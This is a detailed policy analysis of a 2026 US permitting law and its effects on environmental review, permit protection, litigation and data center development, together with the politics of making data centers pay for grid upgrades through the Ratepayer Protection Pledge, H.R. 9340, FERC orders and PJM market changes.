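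The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19. Fifteen Democrats, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, voted for it, and Republicans Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds voted against it, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The House agreed to the bill 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later at the Interior Department.

The senators had negotiated for years, but Trump signed the bill only nine weeks after it was introduced. Earthjustice (2026) complained that Congress had held no hearing and produced no committee report. Judges sometimes use committee reports to interpret unclear laws, and several parts of this law are unclear. Most of the detailed analyses cover the September bill or the November substitute, so the final wording may differ in places from what they describe.

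### What each side got

Wind and solar companies wanted transmission lines from windy and sunny regions to cities. They also wanted protection from the president, whose administration had halted work in 2025 on offshore wind farms that already had federal permits. Oil and gas companies wanted easier approval for pipelines, and they feared that the next Democratic president might cancel their permits, since Biden had canceled the Keystone XL pipeline's permit on his first day in office. A clause that stops agencies from canceling issued permits was therefore valuable to both industries.

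Construction unions wanted the work, and Heinrich's office promised more than 100,000 jobs. Unions, the Business Roundtable and the head of the American Clean Power Association praised the bill, while most environmental groups opposed it (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers, renewable energy*). But Abigail Dillen, president of Earthjustice's political arm, called the transmission and grid package, a large part of the bill, "excellent" (Zniber, 2026, *Earthjustice Action Responds to Manager’s Amendment for Senate Permitting Bill*).

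The sponsors expect different results from the law. Whitehouse wanted more renewable energy, which Trump has shown little interest in supporting (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). Trump's agencies will run the new system for its first two years, so they will decide which projects get early permits and the protection against cancellation that follows.

That was probably the main reason only 46 House Democrats voted yes. Dillen argued that voters had just elected a Congress to restrain Trump, and that the bill would give him two more years of greater power with fewer guardrails. She also objected to its effects on tribes and warned that it would speed up immigration detention centers as well as data centers. Democrats were about to take control of Congress, so a member who disliked the terms could hope for better ones in January. But Blum reports that observers thought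 any version was less likely to pass then, so the Democratic sponsors had reason to take the deal while they could.

The sponsors also argued that the climate benefits justified the harm to environmental law, but those benefits look modest. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, cites the analysis the sponsors relied on, by the research firm Rhodium Group. In its middle case, the bill would cut the power sector's annual greenhouse gas emissions by 3% in 2040. The estimate leaves out the bill's protection of issued permits, which could help wind farms or gas plants, depending on who gets the permits.

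Data centers became a large part of the argument partly because opponents saw that they were unpopular. Heatmap News reports that, according to a leaked transcript, environmental groups planned to tie the bill to data centers within hours of its release. Some supporters wrongly answered that the bill would not help data centers at all. Easier permits for gas pipelines and power lines are bound to help an industry whose main constraint is power.

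There is little evidence that AI companies' political ties produced the act. Congress had failed to agree on permitting reform for decades before the companies needed gigawatts of power, and half of the sponsors belong to the party that AI executives have courted less. Earlier drafts might still show that an AI firm's lobbyists shaped particular clauses.

### Faster and narrower reviews

The new law adds deadlines that developers can enforce. Earthjustice reads the substitute as also setting a one-year limit for federal permits that need neither an environmental assessment nor an impact statement. That limit could matter for a simple approval that an agency has not acted on.

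Another change reduces disputes between agencies. The lead agency's decision about the level of review binds the other agencies with a say over a project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which describes the September bill. If the lead agency decides that a short assessment is enough, another agency can't insist on a full impact statement.

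The law makes reviews narrower in several ways:

- it shortens the list of federal actions that count as "major" and so require a review
- an agency can combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover a project that none of them covers alone
- a state or tribal review can replace the federal one if it is "functionally equivalent"
- an agency need not consider research that appears after it announces the review

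Critics object most to the last two. Bookbinder argued that under the September bill, a state or tribal review could replace NEPA without having to meet any standard of adequacy. An agency could also ignore a new study of turbine pollution, for example, even if a neighbor submitted it before the comment deadline. Some cutoff is arguably reasonable, because opponents could otherwise keep a review open by producing new studies, but a cutoff at the end of the comment period would have prevented that without excluding evidence the agency was still asking for.

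The act also creates exclusions for putting higher-capacity wires on existing transmission lines and for upgrading existing gas pipelines. The R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) defends both as appropriate. These seem to be among the less risky changes because the builder mostly works in an existing corridor. However, a larger pipeline can supply a much larger power plant.

The act will not matter much for most federal decisions. Zapatka (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analyzed about 31,500 energy-related reviews for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, and found that 91% were already categorical exclusions. The act will mainly affect the large pipelines, power lines and power plants in the remaining 9%. The dataset is incomplete for some important agencies, so the exact share may be off.

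Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, Joule Post reports, so few reviews will probably speed up before then. Staffing could delay them further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that good permitting requires Congress to both authorize and appropriate money for permitting staff. A short-staffed agency facing a deadline will be tempted to write a thin review, and the new limits on lawsuits make doing so much safer for the agency.

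### What opponents can still do in court

Cutting the deadline to sue from six years to 150 days is probably one of the act's least important limits on lawsuits, though it sounds like the most drastic. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* looked at 27 federal cases against renewable energy projects and found that opponents had filed 22 of them within 120 days of the agency's decision. At most five would have missed the new deadline. Bookbinder, who opposes nearly everything else in the act, agrees that anyone involved in a review has enough time to decide whether to sue. Lawsuits would also start in a federal appeals court, where a one-page petition is enough to open a case.

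A more serious obstacle for neighbors is that only people who commented during the review can sue. National environmental groups will comment on everything, but a family that first hears about a pipeline when the surveyors arrive may have lost its chance to sue.

The most important change is that a judge who finds the review inadequate can no longer cancel the project's approval, which "shall remain in effect" while the agency does more work.

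Preventing judges from halting projects over NEPA errors should greatly reduce the delay that lawsuits cause, because developers can build while a case goes on. Even the suits that agencies won used to delay projects by years, partly because few lenders want to finance a pipeline that a judge might halt halfway.

It also removes most of the reason to do the review well. Bookbinder gives the example of a two-page impact statement that finds a coal plant in a poor neighborhood would have no significant effects. At most, a court could order the agency to write a longer statement, and the plant might be running by then. Agencies have other reasons to be careful, including professional pride and fear of embarrassment, so two-page statements are unlikely to become normal. But an agency whose political leaders want a project approved quickly now has little to lose in court.

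### Permits that agencies can hardly take back

The most disputed part of the act is section 1401, on "project certainty." It bars federal agencies from taking new action to revoke, suspend or materially change a permit that was in effect on or after November 6, 2026. It covers any kind of project with a sponsor outside the federal government, so it should protect the data center near Boulder City, Nevada, that the Bureau of Land Management approved in June.

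The rule has exceptions, including one for preventing harm to human health or the environment, but the harm must be "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate." Earthjustice points out that this would exclude a project that slowly raises cancer risks. The substitute also contains a vague catch-all exception and a savings clause, which might soften the rule or might only lead to more legal disputes.

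Section 1402 goes further by letting developers sue the government for treating their type of project unfairly. A wind company, for example, could point to a fall in wind permits compared with the previous ten years. The September bill used five years, and Earthjustice welcomed the longer period because it stops Trump's current term from being the only baseline. If the developer wins, the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent federal account that pays court awards. The substitute requires a court to order the payment or approve the settlement, so that officials who favor the developer can't quietly settle a weak case.

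Bookbinder expects these payments to strongly deter agencies from changing permits. An agency that tried to change one and failed to prove that an exception applied could owe billions of dollars, and most officials would rather leave a bad permit alone than take that risk. The payments could protect a wind farm under Trump and a gas pipeline under a later Democratic president.

*How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the act, describes the problem behind these rules as political abuse that threatens all infrastructure. That description is fair, because companies will not spend billions on a project if each new president can cancel it, and wind developers had recently seen this happen. But the rules also cover much more than political abuse.

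### Water, wildlife and historic sites

States have used section 401 of the Clean Water Act to stop fossil fuel projects by refusing to certify that they meet water quality standards. A state that refuses must now show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no change or reasonable condition would make the project acceptable, according to Bookbinder. Normally, whoever challenges an agency's decision must prove it wrong. The rule reverses that burden only for refusals, so a neighbor who challenges a state's approval still has to prove the state wrong. The substitute also exempts gas pipelines and transmission lines from certification for most of their effects on rivers and wetlands.

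Wastewater discharge permits last ten years instead of five, as do the nationwide permits that developers use for small wetland fills. The Army Corps of Engineers can consider fewer impacts when it writes a nationwide permit. A court that finds a Clean Water Act flaw in a wetland permit can order the Corps to fix it only if the flaw poses an "imminent and substantial danger to human health or the environment."

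Under the Endangered Species Act, federal wildlife agencies advise on whether a project would jeopardize a protected species. The new law sets a timeline for these consultations and allows the Interior Department to hand them to a state. Bookbinder warns that states with little interest in wildlife would stop protecting it, citing similar handovers under the clean air and water laws as evidence. But a state with good biologists and a small backlog might do the job faster and just as well. The provision's weakness is that Interior can judge a state by what it may be able to do in the future.

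Agencies can also approve a project despite harm to a historic site if "other considerations" outweigh preservation. The act does not define these considerations and makes the decision very hard to challenge. Johnson (2026) reports in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that a follow-up bill, S. 5848, would align the rules on when federal funding triggers environmental and historic reviews. The Senate passed it on the day Trump signed the act, and the House planned to consider it the following week.

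### Transmission lines and help for towns

States have long been reluctant to approve transmission lines that mainly serve other states, because their residents live with the towers while customers elsewhere get most of the power. The act's transmission title covers permits, planning between regions, and faster connection of new power plants. It also bans the "right of first refusal," which lets an existing utility claim a new line before competitors can bid for it.

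The federal role in permits still worries landowners. S. 5848 would let FERC require the builder of a line to restore the land. If the builder failed to do so, FERC would have to order repairs at the builder's expense. Developers would have to keep a log of their dealings with landowners. The bill would also exempt some data centers from part of the act's rules on who pays for power.

Two smaller sections concern data centers directly. The Data Center Community Assistance Program offers technical advice to local governments, according to Blum. A county board used to approving barns and gas stations may not know how much water a 300-megawatt campus needs or whether the developer's noise study is reliable. An independent adviser could help it ask for better terms. The advice could lead to more approvals if it shows that residents' worst fears are unfounded, or to more rejections if it shows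 that the developer's promises are wrong.

The other section covers data collection on "computational load entities," the act's term for large computing customers such as data centers. Edwards writes, citing a fact sheet from Heinrich, that utilities would have to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers. This should improve the forecasts that utilities use to plan power plants. The range in the Energy Department's last projection for 2028 was too wide to be much use for deciding how many gas plants to build. Electricity figures might also help the government locate the largest computing sites, but they would not reveal which models a company trains there.

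### What changes for the 300-megawatt campus

For the hypothetical campus on private land, the act changes some of the approvals and leaves others alone.

| What the developer needs | What the act changes |
|---|---|
| Zoning, building permits, water and sewer | Nothing directly, though the county can get technical advice |
| State siting approval for the gas plant | Nothing |
| Air permits | Nothing apparent |
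| Stormwater and wastewater permits | Last ten years instead of five, but no faster to obtain |
| Permit to fill the wetland | Nationwide permits last longer; courts can rarely order changes |
| State certificate on water quality | The state needs much stronger evidence to refuse |
| NEPA review of the wetland permit | Narrower, and an inadequate review no longer cancels the permit |
| Consultation on protected species | A timeline applies, and a state may take over |
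| Consultation on historic sites | The Corps can override objections more easily |
| Short transmission line within the state | Probably little, as most of the reforms concern larger lines |
| Technical study of the grid connection | Possibly faster, if reforms for power plants clear the queue |
| Branch of an interstate gas pipeline | No state water certificate for most effects, but FERC still has to approve it |

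Most of the steps the act shortens are needed because of the wetland and the pipeline. If the developer redraws the site plan to avoid the wetland and gets gas from an in-state pipeline, the act does almost nothing for the campus's own permits.

Even with the wetland, the campus may not open sooner. Suppose the wetland permit and its review took 18 months before the act and now take nine. If the gas turbines arrive in three years and the state takes two years to issue the air permit, the developer still has to wait for the turbines. The earlier wetland permit helps only if the developer can't start leveling the ground without it and has little time to spare.

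The developer gains more from the lower risk of a lawsuit. Before the act, opponents could wait until the buildings were half finished and then ask a judge to cancel the wetland permit over a weak environmental study. Few waited that long, but the possibility worried lenders. The act rules it out, which could reduce borrowing costs on a multibillion-dollar project even if no one sues.

The act helps developers much more on federal land, where the federal process is a large part of the approval and speeding it up could let a site open sooner. The Energy Department's campuses at Paducah and perhaps Portsmouth are therefore more likely to benefit than most data centers, though the act won't speed up the cleanup of contaminated soil.

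The act can benefit even a campus that needs no federal permits, because the campus may buy power from a plant or line that needed one. Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, expect the act to make connections to the grid and the gas network cheaper and quicker, but warn that it does nothing about data centers' noise, air pollution or water use. They are right about the act itself, though state and local permits still cover much of this harm.

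### The promised investment and the permits that stay

Trump predicted the largest infrastructure boom since the interstate highways. The White House claims in *President Trump’s Historic Permitting Reform Legislation Will Lower Costs, Unleash American Energy* (2026) that the act will unlock $1.5 trillion in new energy investment.

That number is hard to take at face value, because measuring what the act adds would require subtracting everything companies would have built without it. The Paducah campus alone involves more than $100 billion of private investment, and the Energy Department announced it in July, two months before the senators introduced their bill. A total that includes a few projects like that could reach $1.5 trillion even if the act caused little of it. Faster permits also don't increase the supply of turbines, transformers or electricians, which the new projects would have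 to compete for.

Still, the act could lead to a lot of investment even if the true figure is a fraction of the official one. A transmission line, for example, can take a decade to approve, and its absence may hold back several wind farms and factories at once. Even Earthjustice, which is not an ally of Trump, agrees that the act's grid reforms are badly needed.

Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) objects that none of the exceptions covers a permit that a later administration finds to have broken federal law, and calls such approvals "forever permits." If officials wrongly approved a power plant in 2027, their successors in 2029 might have to leave the permit in place unless the harm was immediate.

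The act also makes it harder to correct an illegal permit in court at the start, which is when supporters could argue it should be corrected. Only people who commented can bring a NEPA case, they have 150 days to do so, and the judge can't cancel the permit. An error that nobody spots in time could last as long as the project does. Earthjustice's objection is convincing because the act combines the two limits, and either would be easier to defend without the other.

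Congress could have protected wind farms without going so far by making an exception for permits that a court had found illegal, though developers who had done nothing wrong would have had somewhat less certainty. An exception that left the decision to agencies would have given developers almost no protection, because a president who dislikes wind power could always claim that earlier permits were illegal. The act mostly binds agencies, and a later Congress can repeal it or cancel a particular permit by law. That is a real safeguard, but it will not help with an ordinary wetland permit, because few members of Congress will ever hear about it.

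### What the act cannot reach

Most data centers stand on private land, where the act does not override local zoning. Congress has limited local power over infrastructure before, in a 1996 telecommunications law that restricts towns' grounds for refusing cell towers. A similar rule for data centers would have helped AI developers more than most of what Congress passed. It would also have been very unpopular, because many Americans would oppose a data center near their home.

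In the first half of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed 106 data center projects worth about $198 billion. The country lost less construction than that, because a delayed project may open only a few months late and a blocked one may move to the next county. But each move still delays the developer, and the federal government has been trying to reduce such delays.

In the November elections, data centers were a significant issue in local races and ballot measures across the country. A ballot measure can be worse for a developer than a hostile county board, because the developer can negotiate with a board by offering a smaller campus, quieter fans or a new fire station, while voters generally get a yes-or-no question. A vote against a project also gives the board political cover to refuse the next one.

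Governors also have influence, and new ones take office in January 2027. They typically appoint the heads of the agencies that issue air and water permits, and in many states they choose the commissioners who regulate utilities. A governor who promised cheaper electricity could use these agencies to slow a campus or push for new conditions without federal help, and one who wants the tax revenue could just as easily speed up the permits.

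The act's limits on lawsuits do not apply to state law, so a state judge can still stop construction if state law allows it. According to Arnold & Porter, opponents in several states argue that officials wrongly exempted part of a project from environmental review or left connected facilities, such as a power plant, out of the review. Now that opponents can achieve less in federal court, some will probably take more of their disputes to state courts and county meetings, where they already do well.

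Kircher and Cha argue that the act takes away chances for communities to influence where data centers go. This is true for projects that need a federal permit, but many do not, and those projects never required a NEPA review.

### No condition on AI safety

The act does not appear to contain any conditions on AI safety or model security. The substitute has sections on subjects as specific as geothermal royalties and wildfire emissions, but none on testing AI models, protecting their weights or reporting dangerous capabilities. The sections specifically about data centers cover electricity costs, electricity data and advice to towns.

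One defense of the omission is that permits would be a poor tool for AI safety. A rule tied to federal permits would miss most data centers, and a company could avoid it by moving a building away from a wetland. But Congress did not need to attach safety terms to permits, because unlike an agency, it can require every frontier developer to submit its models for testing, wherever the servers are. The lack of safety conditions in the act is therefore weaker evidence of a bad bargain than the Energy Department's failure to announce any for its own land. Members who wanted AI rules could reasonably have kept them out of a bill that was already hard to pass.

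The protection for issued permits could still make later safety rules harder to apply at particular sites. Bookbinder reads the clause so broadly that a project with any federal permit would be nearly immune to changes in federal law. On this reading, a data center company might argue that its wetland permit exempts it from a future agency rule on protecting model weights. That argument seems weak, because a permit to fill a wetland does not cover what the company runs on its servers, and a judge would probably see the difference.

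The risk is greater for leases of federal land. The act's changes to NEPA define "authorization" to include a lease. If the word has the same meaning in section 1401, a later administration may be unable to add security or testing terms to the leases at Paducah and Portsmouth without the tenants' consent. The terms the Energy Department writes into the leases before signing would then matter a great deal.

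## Who pays for data center electricity

The permitting act should make it easier to build power lines for data centers, and one section covers who pays for them. In March 2026, AI companies pledged to cover the cost themselves, but the pledge was unenforceable. Nine months later, Congress made part of the pledge law, though federal regulators still have to write the rule that puts it into effect.

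### How a new power line reaches household bills

When a utility builds a power line or a substation, it pays up front and recovers the money from customers over several decades, along with interest, taxes and a profit for its shareholders. Regulators decide which customers pay. Traditionally, the utility adds the cost of the upgrade to the cost of its existing grid and divides the total among all customers. This is reasonable when demand grows because of thousands of small customers, but harder to defend when the utility builds the upgrade for one "large load," a customer that draws enough electricity to affect the grid.

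Suppose the hypothetical 300-megawatt campus needs a $500 million grid upgrade, and the utility recovers 12% of that, or $60 million, each year. Before the campus connects, the grid costs $174 million a year and the other customers use 17.4 terawatt-hours, so they pay $10 per megawatt-hour for the grid. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $100. The campus adds 2.6 terawatt-hours a year, which brings the total to 20 terawatt-hours.

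| Who pays for the upgrade | Household's grid charge per year | Campus's payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| No campus and no upgrade | $100 | None |
| Everyone, in proportion to use | $117 | $30 million |
| The campus, which pays nothing toward the old grid | $100 | $60 million |
| The campus, which also pays its share of the old grid | $87 | $83 million |
| The other customers, because the campus never opens | $134 | None |

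The household pays $17 more a year if everyone shares the cost of an upgrade it did not need, but saves $13 if the campus pays for the upgrade and its share of the old grid. Utilities usually divide these costs by demand at peak hours rather than by yearly use, which changes the amounts, but the choice is still between sharing the upgrade's cost and charging it to the campus.

A cheaper upgrade could lower household bills even if all customers shared the cost. If the upgrade cost $200 million, the household would pay $99, because the campus would help pay for the existing grid. Burgess (2026) argues in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that rates should generally fall when sales grow faster than costs. But Burgess warns that some utilities combine old sales figures with new cost estimates, which locks in higher rates.

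Outsiders often can't tell which row of the table applies to them. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) explains that utilities ask state regulators to keep their contracts with data centers confidential. Technology companies have also repeatedly told regulators that they could go elsewhere if rates are unfavorable, and few officials want to lose a large investment that the governor has already praised.

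New power plants affect bills too. In some states, the utility owns the plants and recovers their cost much as it does for a power line. In others, it buys power on a regional market. If data centers' demand grows faster than supply, they can push up the market price for everyone. A household could then pay more even if data centers paid for their own lines and all the electricity they used. Americans for Clean Energy Grid's *Federal Transmission Pricing Vol 2* (2026) notes that in many regions, policies on power supply may involve more money than those on transmission.

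### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Electricity prices had risen 6.3% in a year when seven companies came to the White House on March 4, 2026 to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* lists what they agreed to do:

- build, bring or buy new power generation for their data centers
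- pay for all the power delivery upgrades that the data centers require
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the electricity
- coordinate with grid operators to make backup generation available in emergencies
- hire and train workers from the surrounding communities

The promise to pay for unused electricity is important because it covers the case in the last row of the table, where a utility builds for a campus that never opens and its other customers get the bill.

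One of Trump's stated reasons for the event was that the companies "need some PR help" because people expected data centers to raise their bills. *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that experts thought the federal government probably could not enforce the deal, since states regulate most of the electricity supply. Lena Moffitt, who runs the environmental group Evergreen Action, objected that customers had no way to check whether the companies kept their word.

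A company cannot keep the pledge alone, even if it intends to, because what it pays depends on the utility's tariff, a schedule of prices and terms that a regulator has approved. If the tariff spreads the cost of an upgrade across all customers, a data center that pays its bill in full still covers only part of that cost. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Harvard initiative, argues that utilities have been undermining the pledge in this way by adding billions of dollars of data center upgrades to rates that everyone pays. Utilities justify this with a 1994 FERC pricing policy, which Peskoe considers a poor fit for the data center boom.

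Trump expanded the pledge in July 2026, but it remained nonbinding. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* reports that 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies had signed by then, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. Adding utilities and governors made sense because utilities propose the tariffs and governors often choose the regulators who approve them.

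Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, told the newspaper that technology companies that had signed were opposing a state bill to make them deliver on their promises. A company can support the principle and still honestly object to a particular bill. But the opposition shows why consumer groups wanted someone other than the companies to decide what counted as paying their share.

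Passing a state law does not settle who pays, either. In May 2026, Florida passed a law requiring utilities to propose tariffs that protect other customers from data center costs. Duke Energy, later listed among the pledge's signers, filed a tariff that the state's Office of Public Counsel said did not comply, according to *How does a new law protect Floridians* (Meszaros, 2026). Florida's law did at least provide a legal standard for judging the tariff.

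### A House bill that states could decline

The House tried to write the pledge into law with the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, sponsored by Republican Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democrat Kathy Castor of Florida. Its federal standard would have data centers pay the full cost of the power plants, transmission lines and local equipment built to serve them. State regulators would have to consider the standard but could reject it. Evans presented this as a virtue, saying the bill "does not impose a federal mandate," as Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026) reports.

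The original bill could cover any nonresidential customer with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts, including a factory. The House Energy and Commerce Committee kept the threshold but narrowed the bill to data centers before approving it 52 to 0 on July 21. According to BTW Media, the threshold applies to the combined demand of a site or campus, so a developer could not avoid the standard by splitting a campus into smaller buildings. States would also consider requiring financial assurances, which protect other customers if a developer abandons a project.

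The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, complained that the narrower bill left households exposed to costs from other industries. *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) made a similar argument. The argument has merit, because an aluminum smelter can need the same new substation as a data center of equal size. But voters were angry about data centers, and *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026) describes a committee focused on those facilities.

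Google and Microsoft backed the bill in June, before the committee narrowed it. Microsoft called it an important step, and Google hoped it would make all operators "follow Google's lead." Amazon supported the idea, while Meta, Oracle and xAI did not respond to Portuondo's questions for *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* (2026). A company that already expects to pay for its upgrades has good reason to want its competitors to pay too. Supporting the bill also carried little risk, since any state that wanted data centers badly enough could reject the standard.

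The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 on September 16, with an endorsement from the national association of counties (Duyshart, *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*). A bill that imposed large costs on a powerful industry would be unlikely to pass by such a margin. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way as states adopted special tariffs for large loads (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

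The Senate was less interested. Mike Lee, who chairs its energy committee, had said in June that data center legislation was not a priority. The Senate apparently failed to advance the bill on September 30 (Jones, 2026, *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*). The same day, Lee and three other senators introduced the permitting bill, which took a different approach to ratepayers by relying on FERC.

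### Whether FERC or the states connect large loads

The administration had already tried to give FERC a larger role. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the commission to consider rules for connecting new loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission grid. He proposed that the customers pay for all the grid upgrades they needed, and asked FERC to act by April 30, 2026. The Energy Department can send FERC a proposal and set a deadline, but the commissioners decide what to do with it.

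This was a large change from November 2024, when FERC refused to let a Pennsylvania nuclear plant supply more power directly to an Amazon data center next door. Colwell's *From rejection to national rulemaking*, a law firm's history of the period, describes how the department, FERC, the White House and Congress intervened over the next 18 months.

Legal authority over data centers is hard to assign because they are retail customers, which states regulate, and also use the interstate grid, which FERC regulates. States can argue that they have always overseen customer connections and would lose bargaining power if FERC could order a connection before they had agreed on rates. The argument for federal rules is that a gigawatt campus affects power flows and costs far beyond the state that approved it.

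Maryland illustrates the second problem. Its electricity customers help pay for regional transmission lines that serve data centers in other states, and its regulators can't change how the region divides the cost. In May 2026 the state's consumer advocate, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, filed a complaint with FERC arguing that data centers should pay the full upfront cost of network upgrades, with appropriate credits, and for their continuing use of the system (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2026). This proposal is close to the fourth row of the table, in which household charges fall.

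FERC made its main decision on June 18, seven weeks after the date Wright had asked for. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules for large loads but stopped short of what the administration wanted. FERC's "show cause" orders require an operator to defend its current rules or propose better ones. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

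FERC's order for the PJM region (FERC, 2026) names utilities that own transmission lines as well as PJM itself. However, consumer advocates from five states said it failed to address who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). Inside Climate News was more optimistic about the order's effect on Maryland's complaint in *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*. The article also quotes a letter urging FERC to make PJM's cost rules match the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The pledge was not binding, but it gave consumer advocates a useful record of what the companies had called fair.

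In August, Senator Heinrich, later a coauthor of the permitting act, proposed a bill to settle the jurisdictional question. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section* shows that the bill would have given FERC authority over the connection of loads of 150 megawatts or more. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* notes that Heinrich's bill covered only transmission costs, whereas H.R. 9340 also covered power plants and local equipment. Congress could choose between H.R. 9340's broader standard, which states might reject, and Heinrich's narrower one, which FERC would oversee.

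### The White House and the PJM power market

PJM, the nation's largest grid operator, runs the power market in 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. Its capacity auction pays plant owners to have power available in a future year. A forecast of many new data centers raises the amount of capacity that PJM must buy, which can raise the price for all its customers years before the data centers open.

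In January 2026 the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the region's governors pressed PJM to change this. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Spotlight BYOG* (2026), they wanted large loads to bring their own generation and companies that build power plants to have more certain revenue. The White House called its intervention unprecedented and said that technology companies would pay for the new plants whether or not they used the power. The national pledge two months later included the same condition.

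All 13 governors signed the statement of principles, but neither they nor the president can order PJM to rewrite its market rules, which need FERC's approval. In July a White House spokeswoman complained that PJM had still not implemented the principles and told it to act "before it is too late."

PJM has since proposed leaving new large loads out of its calculation of future power needs unless they bring their own new supply, beginning with the auction for 2029/2030, according to the American Public Power Association. Other customers would then not have to bid against them for scarce capacity. Data centers that didn't bring their own supply would presumably have to accept a higher risk of losing power in a shortage, which would give them a reason to build or buy generation. PJM would also keep a registry of large loads.

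The registry addresses bad forecasting, which is another way costs can fall on the wrong people. Developers may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Energy Department made a rare filing at FERC in October 2026, arguing that continuously tracking delayed and canceled projects could help assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible.

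A month later, analysts at Jefferies said PJM's special "backstop" purchase of new power could shrink from the planned 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. That is roughly enough for two of the hypothetical campuses. The White House had predicted that its intervention would lead to the largest development of power plants in US history, which now looks doubtful. But a smaller purchase may benefit households, who could otherwise have paid for plants that no data center needed.

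### What the permitting act makes binding

The new rules are in section 2107 of the Senate substitute, titled "Ratepayer protection." *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as they stood before the Senate passed the bill. Under that version, utilities would have to charge data centers more for transmission service and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay. States could add further protections through an optional "Ratepayer Protection Floor."

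The direct obligation therefore falls on utilities. Data centers must pay the approved rate to get transmission service. FERC enforces the obligation through its power to approve or reject the transmission rates that utilities propose. This is much stronger than the pledge, under which a company that broke its promise would have faced little except bad publicity.

The act's rule on dividing data center costs will take time to have any effect. FERC has three months to propose it and another year to finish it, according to Camacho and Tamborrino (2026), in *Congress notched the permitting reform win*. Counting from the signing, the proposal is due in early March 2027 and the final rule a year later. FERC must write at least eight rules under the act, including this one, and it lost more than 10% of its staff in 2025.

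Goggin and colleagues of the consulting firm Grid Strategies estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the bill, $35 billion more than under current policy. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, supported their work. The estimate depends on how many data centers companies build and on the rule FERC eventually writes, so it is better evidence that the section could matter than of how much any household will save.

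In ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026), Wright said that under the law, anyone developing a data center has now "got to develop power to supply it" and must bring capital upfront so that the surrounding community's prices do not rise. These requirements go further than the transmission charges Goggin and colleagues describe and the payments for grid upgrades Senator Whitehouse mentioned in the same article. States still have most of the authority over power plants, so Wright may have been describing what they could require under the optional floor.

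It is also uncertain which data centers will pay. Whitehouse said the rules would cover current and future ones, while the Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) refers only to new ones. Exempting existing data centers, which already benefit from expensive upgrades, would save them a lot of money at other customers' expense. The follow-up bill, S. 5848, could further narrow the group of data centers that pay.

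State regulators can still weaken or strengthen the result. FERC controls how transmission costs reach local utilities, but states largely control how utilities divide those costs among their customers. If a data center raises a utility's transmission charge and the state lets the utility spread the increase across all customers, households still pay part of it. This is why Americans for a Clean Energy Grid expected, a few months before the act passed, that state tariffs would remain the main way to hold large customers to their promises. Such tariffs can require minimum bills and deposits, which a general rule on transmission prices may not.

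### Why this promise became law

The pledge quickly became law because voters could see power prices rising. Opposition to those increases had helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. By the summer of 2026, the consulting firm ICF was projecting that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. Republicans were also under pressure. When Jon Husted of Ohio introduced the Senate version of H.R. 9340, his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, was attacking him over data centers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas faced the same attacks from his opponent.

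It also helped that the companies could afford it. In the example, the campus pays $83 million a year if it covers the whole upgrade and a share of the old grid, against $30 million if everyone shares the upgrade. The $53 million difference is large for a utility's other customers but small for the owner of a multibillion-dollar AI campus, who may lose more from a few months' delay. The companies had already said publicly that they would pay, which made it awkward to oppose a law that required it. The law also eased permitting for the lines and pipelines they needed.

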